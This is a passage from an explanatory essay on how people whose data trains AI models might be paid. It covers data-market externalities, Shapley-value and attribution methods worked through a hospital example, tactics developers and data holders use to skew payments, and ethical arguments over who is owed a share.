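| Intermediary keeps | 124.75 | 62.3 |

When the data has no names attached, the customers receive 0.375 in total whether there are ten of them or a million, while the merchant's payment to the intermediary grows in proportion to their number. In a large market, the intermediary therefore keeps almost all of the information's value to the merchant. In this example, the customers lose 187.7 through the merchant's better-informed pricing and the merchant gains only 125.1, so the trade goes ahead even though it harms society overall.

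Customers are paid much more when their data carries their names. Nobody else's record fully reveals a particular person's taste, so the intermediary has to pay that person for it. Bergemann and colleagues find that the intermediary prefers to remove names whenever doing so raises the total gain to society, as it does here. Removing names gives customers more privacy but less money.

Trade can also be too low in the model. Suppose people's tastes are unrelated but the same error distorts everyone's idea of their own taste. Pooling the data would remove the error and could benefit everyone. But the merchant can learn about a person only if it has that person's own record. The person requires three eighths of the share explained in return for the record and the merchant pays only a quarter, so no intermediary could profit.

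Later theory suggests that other people's data does not always do harm. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that charges 3 if it thinks more than a third of a group would pay that much, and otherwise charges 1. Information about one customer can move the insurer's estimate for similar customers across that threshold in either direction, so some pay more and others pay less. Perfect competition between insurers would remove the effect, because prices would no longer depend on customers' willingness to pay. Sun finds that letting customers veto the use of someone else's record in setting their own price works better than either banning disclosure or having no rule.

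A data market can fail even when people's data is unrelated and no buyer has power over its price, as Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024) show in *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*. In their model, a platform that wants to protect customers from a merchant mixes different kinds of customer together, so that the merchant can't tell who would pay more. People who join the mix affect everyone else in it but ignore this when they decide whether to sell their data, and in some cases nobody sells.

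### A photograph and a rare disease

These economic models concern what a buyer can infer about people, but a photographer who licenses pictures for training usually has no secret to protect. The photographer may still fear losing commissions to the trained model. That loss depends on whether someone builds the model, and one photographer's refusal hardly affects that. So a photographer who would want $10,000 to allow the model to exist has little reason to reject $5 if it will exist anyway. The 1,000 sellers are in the same position, except that they lose privacy instead of work.

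The extreme numbers hold only if people are identical, however. If only half of the variation in type is common to the 1,000 people, each seller in the first example receives about 0.084 instead of almost nothing. Together they get about 84, compared with 333 if they could refuse collectively, so the gap is about four to one instead of a million to one. This assumes that the buyer wants to know about each individual. A developer that wants only general patterns is more like the intermediary that sells data without names, and needs to pay much less for what is distinctive about one person.

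*The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) derives the price of a person's data in two extreme cases. If other people's data already contains everything in that person's data, the price is zero. If the data is useless unless everyone contributes, each person receives enough to cover their full loss. A rare-disease study with very few patients is closer to the second case, though rarity alone is not enough. If five patients had identical types in the first example, they would still accept a total of 0.083 if they sold separately, compared with 2.08 if they sold together.

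Even a patient whose record is irreplaceable receives only compensation for the loss, not a share of the developer's gain, because the developer sets the price. If patients benefit from the research, a developer that needs every record could instead charge them to take part, since each would know that refusing would end a project they want. If their records were replaceable, the developer couldn't charge them anything, and they would keep the benefit.

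None of this accounts for the cost of making new work. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models creators who choose how much effort to put into work that a single AI company buys for training. In a simple case, each unit of an original creator's effort is worth 1 to the company, and the cost of the next unit rises steadily from 0. Total value is highest if the creator keeps working until the next unit costs 1. But to get more effort, the company has to raise the rate it pays for every unit, so it earns most by paying 0.5 per unit and gets half that effort.

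Creators whose work closely resembles everyone else's fall short of the best level of effort by a smaller proportion. In a large market made up entirely of such creators, effort is about 79% of the best level. Dai and colleagues call the difference between these creators and more original ones an "originality penalty", though the term doesn't mean that original work earns a lower rate. The shortfall is smaller for work that repeats what others have done because the best level of effort for it is already low. The underpayment comes from the company's power as the only buyer, and the overlap between works determines which creators bear most of it. Dai and colleagues assume that creators have no other customers, which exaggerates the effect on photographers who also sell pictures to magazines.

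### Prices in practice

Published prices for existing work are low, as the theory predicts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal in which the picture library Freepik sold AI companies access to about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or 2 to 4 cents each, and they record no payment to the people who made the images. This doesn't show that the data externality is the cause, because free pictures on the web, a small number of buyers and contracts that leave the bargaining to the library would also push the price down.

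A direct market would be a better test. International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026) covers the launch of Verb, a marketplace where people choose which personal data to sell to companies, including AI developers, and set their own asking price. If the theory is right, a buyer who finds one person's price too high will buy from someone similar.

Developers pay much more for new work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found 3,988 open jobs with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the hourly rates for US residents ranged from $24 at one company to $300 at another. These are advertised rates, not earnings, but even the lowest is hundreds of times what Freepik received for a picture. If a lawyer refuses to write an answer for training, a developer can hire another lawyer, but nobody can extract that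 answer from the work the first lawyer has already done.

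## Measuring what each contribution adds

The prices in the previous section depend on how easily a buyer can replace a seller. Many computer scientists and some economists would rather pay people according to how much their data improves the model. The Shapley value, the best-known way of dividing the credit, is easy to define but hard to calculate. Someone also has to decide beforehand who is eligible for a share, and that decision can affect the payments more than the data does.

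### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose hospitals A, B and C can pool their scans to train a diagnostic tool. A and B are large and have similar patients, while C is small and treats kinds of patients the others rarely see. A tool trained on the scans of either A or B alone is worth $60,000 a year, and one trained on C's alone is worth $20,000. A tool trained on A's and B's scans together is worth only $70,000 because the scans overlap. One trained on C's scans and those of either A or B is worth $90,000, and one trained on all three hospitals' scans is worth $100,000.

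A hospital's *marginal contribution* is how much the tool's value falls without that hospital's data. Paying each hospital that amount is called *leave-one-out*. Without A, the other two still have a tool worth 90, so A gets 10. B also gets 10 and C gets 30. These payments total 50, so half the value goes to nobody. A and B get little because the data from one can largely replace the data from the other. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, point out that two copyright owners with nearly identical data could both get nothing, even if the model depends heavily on the data they share.

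The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the hospitals could join one at a time. Each hospital's credit is the average value it adds when it joins.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
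| C, A, B | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |

The general formula for participant i among n participants is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v is the group's value. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, this fraction is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for following only B, 1/6 for following only C and 1/3 for arriving last. That gives 60/3 + 10/6 + 70/6 + 10/3 = 36.7.

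Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions, or axioms. Each of them takes a position on what is fair.

- *Efficiency*: the payments add up to the whole value. This assumes that everyone with a claim is already a participant, so nothing is left over for users or the public.
- *Symmetry*: two participants who add the same amount to every group get the same payment. Cost, effort and need don't count, so a hospital that spent years collecting scans gets no more than one that had equally useful scans in storage.
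- *Null player*: a participant who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Agreeing to take part earns no reward, and neither does collecting data that turns out to be useless.
- *Linearity*: if the tool earns money in two ways, a participant's total payment is the sum of the payments for each. This rules out a guaranteed minimum, for instance, because counting the same income as two streams would change what people get.

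The axioms also assume that adding value gives someone a claim to it, which is a moral question. The formula does not account for the actual order in which participants joined. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) proposes larger rewards for those who join early, to discourage waiting.

### Who counts as a participant

The hospitals share the whole 100 only because the calculation left out the developer. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as a participant and assigning zero value to any group without it. The developer's payment is then the average value of the data already in the pool when it arrives. It is equally likely to arrive first (when the pool is worth 0), second (46.7 on average), third (83.3 on average) or last (100), so it gets 57.5.

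Each hospital gets 14.2, so C now earns the same as A or B. A hospital earns money only in orders where the developer arrives before it, and other hospitals have often arrived by then too. C's scans keep their full value when other hospitals are already there, whereas A's lose most of theirs once B has joined.

The hospitals' data is the same in every row of this table, and only the list of participants changes.

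| Participants | Hospitals' total | Everyone else's total |
|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals | 100 | 0 |
| Three hospitals acting as one, and a developer | 50 | 50 |
| Three hospitals and a developer | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Three hospitals, a developer and an indispensable chip supplier | 25.7 | 74.3 |

The developer's share grows further if many data holders can supply the same data. Suppose there are n of them and any one is enough. The developer adds the full value unless it arrives before all of them, which happens in 1/(n + 1) of the possible orders, so it gets n/(n + 1) of the value. With one data holder, each side gets half. With nine, the developer gets 90% and each data holder about 1.1%. If the model needs all nine, the ten parties are equally indispensable and each gets 10%.

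Counting a rival developer that could do the same job also changes the result. With nine interchangeable data holders and two interchangeable developers, the developers together get 9/11, or about 82%, so each gets about 41%. The formula doesn't determine whether to include a rival that never trains a model.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the developer's share was much larger than any contributor's, both for a picture in Van Gogh's style and for a Sprite logo. They think this sensibly reflects the developer's foundational role. But the calculation assumes that the developer is indispensable, which almost guarantees the developer a large share.

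*Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (Glinsky and Sokolsky, 2024), a proposal from the company Dataxide, would divide the money from each sale of an AI-generated stock picture among the developer, the person who wrote the prompt, the stock site and the artists. If a sale needs one of each, the Shapley value gives each a quarter. Glinsky and Sokolsky also decide in advance that artists earn credit for style and the developer earns credit for applying a style to new subjects, so most of the credit for a picture of a space shuttle in the style of Van Gogh goes to the developer's model.

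### Estimating contributions

In *Data Shapley* (2019), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the formula to machine learning by letting v stand for a model's performance on a test. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), Jia, Dao and colleagues suggested using the formula to share profits among contributors and to set compensation after data breaches. Neither use is straightforward, because gains in accuracy don't translate directly into money. For example, raising a tool's accuracy from 90% to 95% could turn it from unsaleable to very profitable.

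An exact calculation needs a separate model for every possible group of data holders, which means 7 models for three holders, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. The standard shortcut, described in *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), is to add the data piece by piece in some randomly chosen orders, stopping each time further data makes hardly any difference. This still takes a lot of retraining.

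Wang and colleagues designed a royalty scheme for AI-generated pictures and text, which can't be scored against a right answer. For each output, they measure how much more likely a model is to produce it when a contributor's work is in the training data, and they take the logarithm so that successive gains add up. If Van Gogh's paintings make a picture eight times as likely and Monet's make it twice as likely, regardless of which is added to the training data first, the gains are 3 and 1 in base-two logarithms, so Van Gogh's share of the royalty is 75%.

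One test of the scheme used an existing image generator adapted to different combinations of work by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. Each painter's share was highest for pictures in his own style. In a similar test with a small language model, a collection of medical abstracts got the most credit for text resembling a medical abstract, and proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative score.

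The results made less sense when none of the contributors' data was relevant to the request. In one test, the contributors were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and when the researchers asked for a Coca-Cola logo, the scheme divided the credit almost evenly among them. Wang and colleagues consider this a good result because it favours nobody, but Starbucks would collect royalties on a Coca-Cola logo. The scheme divides each score by the total score, so it pays out the same sum however small the total is. The researchers expect it to work best with a handful of large copyright owners, because small contributors' scores would be tiny and noisy.

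### Scoring the finished model

*Data attribution* methods avoid most of the retraining by using the slopes that training calculates anyway. The one-weight tool from the first section had a weight of 0.5, and the slope of its error on the example with x = 2 and y = 2 was −4. Suppose a user's measurement and the right answer are both 1. The slope of the error on the user's question is 2 × 1 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. The two slopes have the same sign, so learning from the example also improves the user's answer. Multiplying the slopes together and then by the step size of 0.05 gives an estimated improvement of 0.2. The error actually falls from 0.25 to 0.09, an improvement of 0.16.

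*In-Run Data Shapley* adds up estimates like this over a single training run, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, a common method of adjusting the weights. In a small test in *Local Shapley* (2026), the original method took between two and five minutes, but its scores had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the standard Shapley estimate. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) notes that alternatives to the Shapley value that need less computation generally value data by a different rule.

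*Influence functions* estimate how a model would change if an example were missing from training, with a correction for how easily each weight moves. TRAK, EK-FAC and LoGra are well-known methods in or close to this family. Since they approximate leave-one-out, they have the same problem with overlapping data.

Measuring what each contribution adds now takes much less computation. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors, and its software was on average 3.2 times as fast as the best competitor. Each speed test scored only 512 training passages, about 260,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, while large language models train on trillions.

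Accuracy is a bigger problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. When one document taught each fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared in its top 50. The score for EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70% to 45%. Matching words did better, though the invented names made that easy. These failures matter for payment because most facts worth knowing appear in many sources.

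Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the slopes. The standard slope for the correct next word shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word, so a word it predicts with 99% confidence has almost no slope left. Removing this factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested attribution more directly by planting false facts in the training data, removing the ten examples that each method ranked highest, and retraining the model. The false answers became less common, and their frequency fell more with attribution than with simpler methods.

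### How a developer can lower the payments

Slopes that shrink during training are an awkward basis for payment. Once the weight in the one-weight tool reaches 1, the tool predicts the training example perfectly, so the slope is 0 and the example gets no credit, even though the tool learned the answer from it. A developer could therefore reduce an author's credit by training the model more thoroughly on the author's books.

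*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a small model of about 11 million weights trained on 20 old books. It treated 15 books as owned by authors who would be paid and the other five as free to the developer. The payment rule split the money equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest attribution scores.

| Further training | Authors' share of $1 under TRAK | Under LoGra | Correct next characters on authors' text |
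|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68% |
| More training on authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 61% |
| The same, plus mild unlearning of the free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58% |
| The same, plus stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48% |

The unlearning raises the slopes for the free books, so they receive more of the credit. Keating and colleagues argue that the model got more out of the authors' work while the developer paid less for it, because an AI judge recognised the source book in 82% of the model's passages after the strongest treatment, compared with 67% before. The last column is evidence against this, since it shows a loss of accuracy so large that a commercial developer would hardly accept it. The experiment also doesn't show that the trick works on a large model. But the milder treatments use ordinary techniques, so an auditor would struggle to prove that a developer meant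 to cut the payments. Removing the 1 − p factor might weaken the trick, though Keating and colleagues tested only TRAK and LoGra.

Collecting societies are already interested in attribution. Keating and colleagues cite SOCAN, which collects royalties for Canadian musicians and announced a collaboration with the company Musical AI in July 2026. Shutterstock's method is less ambitious. It only counts how much of each person's material a dataset contains, but further training can't change that count.

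### Copies and false names

Data holders can cheat too. Suppose that hospital A copies its archive and enters it under two names. The second copy adds nothing to the tool, but A now has two chances to arrive before B. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give the new weights on A's contribution. With three hospitals, they are 1/2 for arriving first, 1/3 for following one other hospital and 1/6 for following both. The copy raises A's payment from 36.7 to 45 and C's from 26.7 to 27.5, while B's falls from 36.7 to 27.5. With ten entries, A would receive about 56.

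Han and colleagues prove that copying a dataset never reduces its owner's Shapley payment if each additional dataset is worth less when more data is already there. C's scans don't meet this condition, because they add 20 alone and 30 alongside other data. If C copied them, its payment would fall from 26.7 to 25.

One remedy is the *Banzhaf value*, which gives every group equal weight instead of counting orders. A would get 37.5 with or without one copy. But the three hospitals' payments add up to 102.5, more than the tool is worth, so someone would have to scale them down, and that could bring back the incentive to cheat.

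Like copying a dataset, splitting one can raise its holder's payment. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which a model needs all the data from two holders, who get half each. If one holder divides its data between two accounts, the model needs all three accounts, each account gets a third, and that holder gets two thirds. The paper proves that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and always remove the gain from false names. A developer could use the same method. In the hospital example, it could raise its payment from 57.5 to 74.3 by listing its computing division as a separate indispensable participant.

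Burnat and Davidson simulated eight data holders with 60 examples each. Splitting a dataset among three accounts multiplied the cheat's payment by 1.6, and copying as well as splitting multiplied it by 1.74. They propose grouping near-identical examples and paying for each group once. With grouping, copying paid 0.96 times what honesty did. Grouping didn't prevent splitting, because the pieces don't resemble one another. Preventing that requires knowing who owns the accounts, which is easy with three hospitals and hard with anonymous uploaders. Grouping too loosely can also merge honest people's data with a cheat's.

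### Paying with a better model

So far the hospitals have been dividing a fixed sum of money. But a trained model is non-rival, so each hospital could have a copy worth 100 to it. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, propose paying contributors with models of different quality. The participant with the highest Shapley value gets the best model, and everyone else gets one worth

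(own Shapley value / highest Shapley value)^ρ × value of the best model

The exponent ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. At 1, model quality is proportional to the Shapley value, and at 0 everyone gets the best model. The organiser weakens C's model by training it on C's own data and a blurred version of the others' data.

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, object that this can let one participant gain much more from another than it gives back. They require any two participants to benefit equally from each other's presence. If only A and C cooperate, C raises A's model from 60 to 90, so A must raise C's by the same 30, from 20 to 50. C's model would also reach 50 if C worked only with B. When all three cooperate, C's arrival raises A's model from 70 to 100, so A's arrival must raise C's from 50 to 80.

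| Rule | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim and colleagues, ρ = 1 | 100 | 100 | 72.7 |
| Sim and colleagues, ρ = 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
| Filter and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Same model for everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sim and colleagues tested their scheme on small problems, including records of 442 diabetes patients divided among three parties. Most parties did better than they would have alone, but in about 15% of the diabetes and house-price results a party's predictions got worse. They value a model by how much the data narrows down its weights, which doesn't always improve its predictions.

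Payment in kind needs no revenue to share, and it suits hospitals that want a better diagnostic tool. It doesn't help a photographer who fears competition from the model, or a patient who can't run one. It also deliberately wastes value. Under every rule except the last, C's patients get a worse tool than A's and B's, although C's scans improved the shared tool by 30 and a copy of the best version would cost almost nothing.

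## Arguments over who is owed a share

Dividing money by Shapley value assumes that adding value creates a claim to it, but some people would say that loss, need or risk matters more. Five arguments come up repeatedly, often mixed together in the same speech, and they imply paying different people.

Suppose a company trains a tool that looks for lung disease, using a million archived chest scans. The tool reads 2 million new scans a year and earns $20 million after its costs. Five people make useful test cases:

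- a patient whose scan was one of the million
- a patient with a lung disease that only fifty people have
- a clinician who labelled the scans
- an author long dead, whose books helped to train the language model that writes the tool's reports
- a sick person who needs the tool but never contributed any data

### Contribution

1. A model needs training data.
2. People who supply something a product needs deserve a share of what it earns.
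3. Contributors supplied the data.
4. So contributors deserve a share of what the model earns.

The best-known version treats data as labour. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) object that companies treat user data as capital they created by watching willing people, and ignore the users' part in making it. One of them, the economist Glen Weyl, proposed a labour market for data in *Radical Markets* (2018), written with the legal scholar Eric Posner.

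The tool needs scans, but it would work just as well if one of a million patients had withdrawn before training. Supporters can reply that a car factory with 10,000 workers could also manage without any one of them, and nobody thinks that worker should go unpaid. But the factory worker gave up a day to be there, whereas the patient had the scan for their own treatment. If effort is what counts, the clinician and a photographer have good claims, and the patient has hardly any.

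The case for giving suppliers a *share* of profits is weaker than the case for paying them a fair price. The electricity company that powers the training gets its bill paid and has no claim on later profits. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues would answer that data contributors never got a fair price, because they face "data monopsonists", dominant buyers who benefit when everyone treats data as free. The paper looks to competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" to restore the balance. An unfair price is a good reason to pay contributors more. But most employees get a wage agreed in advance, whether or not the product succeeds, so if data is labour, the natural result is a wage. To justify a lasting share, its supporters need to show that contributors are more like investors or co-authors than employees.

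The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related doubt about the idea that people come to own whatever they mix their labour with. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea doesn't come to own the sea. A contributor could reply that a training set, unlike the sea, is made up entirely of what people contributed. This reply supports a claim by the million patients as a group more than a claim by any one of them.

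The hospital can use the contribution argument too, since it paid for the scanners and the staff. *Your medical records are becoming an AI gold mine. Who owns them?* (Liberman, 2026) reports that the director of Rambam, a large Israeli hospital, thinks the information from medical encounters may now be worth more to a hospital than its MRI machine or surgical robot. Rambam collaborated on the article and is an interested party, but its director's view shows how readily a data holder comes to see patients' records as its own asset.

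The legal scholar Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, raises practical objections to paying people for their data. Tiny payments may cost too much to administer, although she notes that online advertising exchanges already price billions of transactions almost instantly. She also expects payment to put the most pressure on people who can least afford to refuse it, making privacy even more of a luxury. Sellers also tend to underestimate the risk of selling their data, because it grows as companies combine data and find new uses for it. People who tagged their friends in online photos in 2009 could not have known that companies would use the pictures ten years later to build facial recognition for the police.

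### Incentive

1. The reason to pay for data is to get data that would not otherwise exist.
2. The scans, posts and books in today's archives already exist.
3. So developers should pay people to make new data and pay nothing for the archives.

Paying for every contribution can be an expensive way to get a few more. Suppose photographers upload a million pictures a year for free and would upload 1.1 million if paid $1 for each. Paying them would cost $1.1 million and bring in 100,000 more pictures, or $11 for each additional picture. A developer would do better to commission the pictures it lacks.

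This is the same problem the hospital faced with its $600,000 archive. If developers never pay for existing work, photographers can expect nothing for their next picture either. Patent law avoids this by promising inventors a reward before they start. So the incentive argument supports a promise to pay for work made from now on, including work that will be old when someone trains on it, but not payment for a photograph from 1995, when nobody was thinking about training image generators.

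Jia and colleagues predict that the supply of good and varied data will shrink if the people who generate it get nothing, but they don't measure this. The effect probably depends on the data. Some photographers might stop uploading, while patients will still have scans because they are ill. Jia and colleagues' better point is that lump-sum sales leave contributors with no financial reason to maintain the quality of the data, keep consent records up to date or report misuse.

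People who care about fairness will also reject the idea that payment exists only to change behaviour. Employers owe last month's wages even though paying them can't change how much work was done. A developer could answer that the employee had a contract, while someone who posted on a forum in 2010 was never promised money, but this doesn't settle whether the forum user should have been.

### Loss

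1. Models leave some people worse off, either by competing with them or by exposing something about them.
2. Whoever profits from causing a loss should make up for it.
3. So developers should compensate the people whom their models harm.

Losing business to a competitor does not generally entitle anyone to compensation. A new restaurant that takes customers from an old one owes it nothing. Illustrators reply that an image generator competes with them using their own work, as if the new restaurant had taken the old one's recipes from its kitchen. American courts consider something similar when they decide whether copying is "fair use", because they look at how much it harms the market for the original. But this reply bases the claim on contribution as well as loss, so an illustrator who never put a picture online could lose just as many commissions and get nothing.

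It is also hard to prove that a model caused a particular loss, because recessions and changes in fashion reduce commissions too. Unemployment insurance does not require that proof, but taxpayers or employers fund it rather than the developer.

Exposure is a different kind of loss, and money may make it worse. In one of Viljoen's examples, a fictional company called TattooView AI collects a picture of Adam's tattoo. Officials use data like this to detain Ben, who has a similar tattoo, as a suspected gang member. Making the company pay Adam would not free Ben, and even if Adam had a right to stop officials from using the picture against him, they could still use it against Ben.

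A lawful market can even weaken the protection people already have. Viljoen describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought access to location data from the company Venntel. ICE might have needed a warrant to get such data directly from phone companies, but buying what any other customer could buy made a constitutional challenge harder. For harms like these, a ban on certain uses would help Ben more than any payment.

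### A common resource

1. Most of a large dataset's value lies in patterns across many people.
2. No individual contributor produced those patterns.
3. What no individual produced belongs to everyone.
4. So the public should receive the value, or decide how to use the data.

Viljoen argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features. The law mostly deals with what she calls the *vertical* relation between a person and the company that collects their data, and largely ignores the *horizontal* relations among the people the data connects.

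But Viljoen wants people to have a democratic say in what data is for, rather than a payment for everyone. Even if everybody shared the gains equally, she writes, companies could still use data in oppressive ways. She illustrates her argument with two imaginary water suppliers that both record every time a household fills a kettle or waters its herbs. Watercorp, a company, could sell what it learns about people's habits to insurers, creditors and employers. Waterorg, the public authority in a drought-prone area, uses the same records to plan how to share out water fairly.

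Rules based on individual consent or payment would treat the two suppliers alike, since either could comply by asking permission or paying a fair price. If a resident called Cate objects to Waterorg's plans and withholds her data, Waterorg can still infer her habits from similar households, so refusing gains her little. If many people refuse, the plans get worse for everyone, and the poorest and driest districts suffer most. Viljoen concludes that Waterorg could legitimately make data collection compulsory, as long as residents have real power over its purposes.

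Her case for collective decisions is stronger than the case for public ownership of the money. Even if no individual produced the value, it doesn't follow that everyone owns it. When a football team wins a prize, the players share it with each other, not with the spectators. The million patients could make the same argument about their scans. A supporter of public ownership could answer that the patients didn't act alone either, since taxpayers often paid for the hospital and earlier patients helped to train the radiologists. If we keep tracing contributions back, we eventually include nearly everybody.

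That makes "everyone" hard to define. If Israeli patients supply the scans and Brazilian hospitals buy the tool, the public could mean Israelis, Brazilians or the whole world. Viljoen herself says that one of the basic questions democratic control raises is how to identify the relevant public.

Public control carries risks too. Viljoen answers that constitutional limits apply to Waterorg but not to Watercorp, and that most of the well-known American scandals over police technology involved private companies selling products to the police. But in the Venntel case, those limits didn't stop ICE, a public agency, from buying the data. Residents who distrust the authority have good reason to want a right of refusal, even if refusals make the water plans worse.

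### The developer's case

1. Developers pay for the computing, the engineers and the failed attempts.
2. People who bear the cost and risk of a project should keep what is left after they have paid their suppliers.
3. Developers obtained their data lawfully, either free or at the price its holders asked.
4. So nobody else has a claim on what is left.

The risk a developer took is easy to overlook once a product has succeeded. If a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of working, a success has to bring in $40 million for the developer to break even on average. Someone who sees only the $40 million would think the developer had made a fortune. But if the success brings in $400 million, those odds account for only a tenth of it. To justify the rest, the developer would have to argue that very large prizes persuade people to try difficult things, or that nobody knew the odds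 beforehand.

The claim that developers obtained data lawfully is disputed in court, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers shows that lawfulness cannot be assumed. When developers did pay for data, the money often went only to a platform.

Defenders of developers also point out that users get most of the benefit. Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, a figure Collis's slides give as 3%. Nordhaus judged that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and that about a fifth of this profit then disappears each year as competitors catch up. If an invention is worth $100 million a year to society, the inventor makes $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. At a discount rate of 9% a year, all of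 the inventor's profits are worth about $26 million today and the whole gain is worth about $1.2 billion, which gives the 2.2%. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), a later version that also covers major industries, again concludes that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction.

The 2.2% counts only profit above the normal return on investment, which innovators also earned. It is also an average across businesses over half a century, so a developer with few serious competitors could keep more.

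The estimate doesn't clearly favour either side. If innovators kept innovating for 2.2% of the gain, they don't need enormous rewards, and a modest payment to contributors might do little damage. But if contributors received 1% of the total gain, and all of it came out of the innovators' profit, they would be taking nearly half of that profit. Which argument is right depends on how many projects are only just worth attempting, which can't be worked out from Nordhaus's average.

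The people who gain as users also aren't necessarily the ones who contributed. Half of American chatbot users value a month's access at $11.40 or less, and a photographer could easily lose more than that in commissions. A patient whose data helped train a tool gains nothing from it if their own hospital can't afford it.

### How the arguments treat the five people

| | Contribution | Incentive | Loss | Common resource | Developer |
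|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient in a million | About $10 a year | Nothing | Compensation if the scan exposes them | The same as everyone | The benefits of the tool, if they need it |
| One patient in fifty | Possibly thousands of dollars | Enough to secure the data | Compensation for a higher risk of exposure | The same as everyone | Whatever price they agreed |
| Clinician | A fee, perhaps a share | A fee | Compensation if the tool takes their work | A fee, then the same as everyone | The agreed fee |
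| Dead author | A share for the heirs | Nothing | Compensation for the heirs' lost sales | Nothing beyond the public's share | Any licence fee the law requires |
| Sick person who never contributed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The same as everyone | The benefits of the tool, at the market price |

The $10 comes from treating the million patients as a single group. If that group and the developer are both indispensable, the Shapley value gives each side half of the $20 million, so the patients' half comes to $10 each. If each patient were instead paid for what the tool would lose without their scan, the payment would be close to zero. In this example, even the argument most favourable to the patient yields a payment that would barely cover the cost of sending it. People who disagree about why contributors deserve money can still agree that one patient in a million won't get much, and that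 patient may care more about who can use the scan and for what.

The clinician's claim is the least controversial. Four of the five arguments support paying the clinician a fee, because the labels took work, wouldn't exist without that work and had an agreed price. The fifth, the loss argument, applies only if the tool later puts the clinician out of work, and it would apply even if the clinician had labelled nothing.

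The patient with the rare disease has several claims to a share. Suppose a version of the tool for this disease earns $1 million a year and needs the scans of all fifty patients. Splitting half of that equally would give each patient $10,000 a year. The incentive argument also supports paying them, because a single refusal could end the project. Their risk of exposure is greater too, since it is much easier to identify someone among fifty people than among a million. The common-resource argument fits this case badly, because the value comes from a few identifiable people rather than a pattern across a population. It would still be uncomfortable if one patient held out for a very large payment while the other forty-nine waited for a diagnosis.

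Arguments based on past contributions and arguments based on future incentives can lead to different conclusions about authors who have died. A dead author contributed, but no payment will lead them to write another book. In the European Union, the United States and many other places, copyright generally lasts for seventy years after the author's death, but few people can have decided to write a novel because of what it might earn their grandchildren. The contribution argument can justify paying heirs only if claims of this kind can be inherited, as a house can. Once copyright expires, anyone can use the books, so the law already treats old works as a common resource.

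The arguments differ most on what is owed to a sick person who never contributed. The company could use $10 million to pay each contributor $10, or to take $5 off the price of each of the 2 million scans. A healthy contributor who never needs the tool is better off with the payment. A non-contributor who needs four scans a year saves $20 with the discount and gets nothing from the payment. Supporters of the contribution argument could say that the health system should look after the sick, and that contributors shouldn't have to fund that care from their share. But the contributed scans came from a health system, often a publicly funded one, that treated the contributors according to need.

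### Two patients whose cells made money

Courts have faced a version of this question over human tissue. The leading American case is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). In 1976, David Golde, a doctor at the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles, recommended removing John Moore's spleen, which was a proper treatment for his hairy-cell leukaemia. Golde and a researcher, Shirley Quan, then used Moore's cells to develop a *cell line*, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Moore flew in from Seattle for follow-up visits until 1983 and gave further samples, including blood and bone marrow, without knowing that Golde had a financial interest in them.

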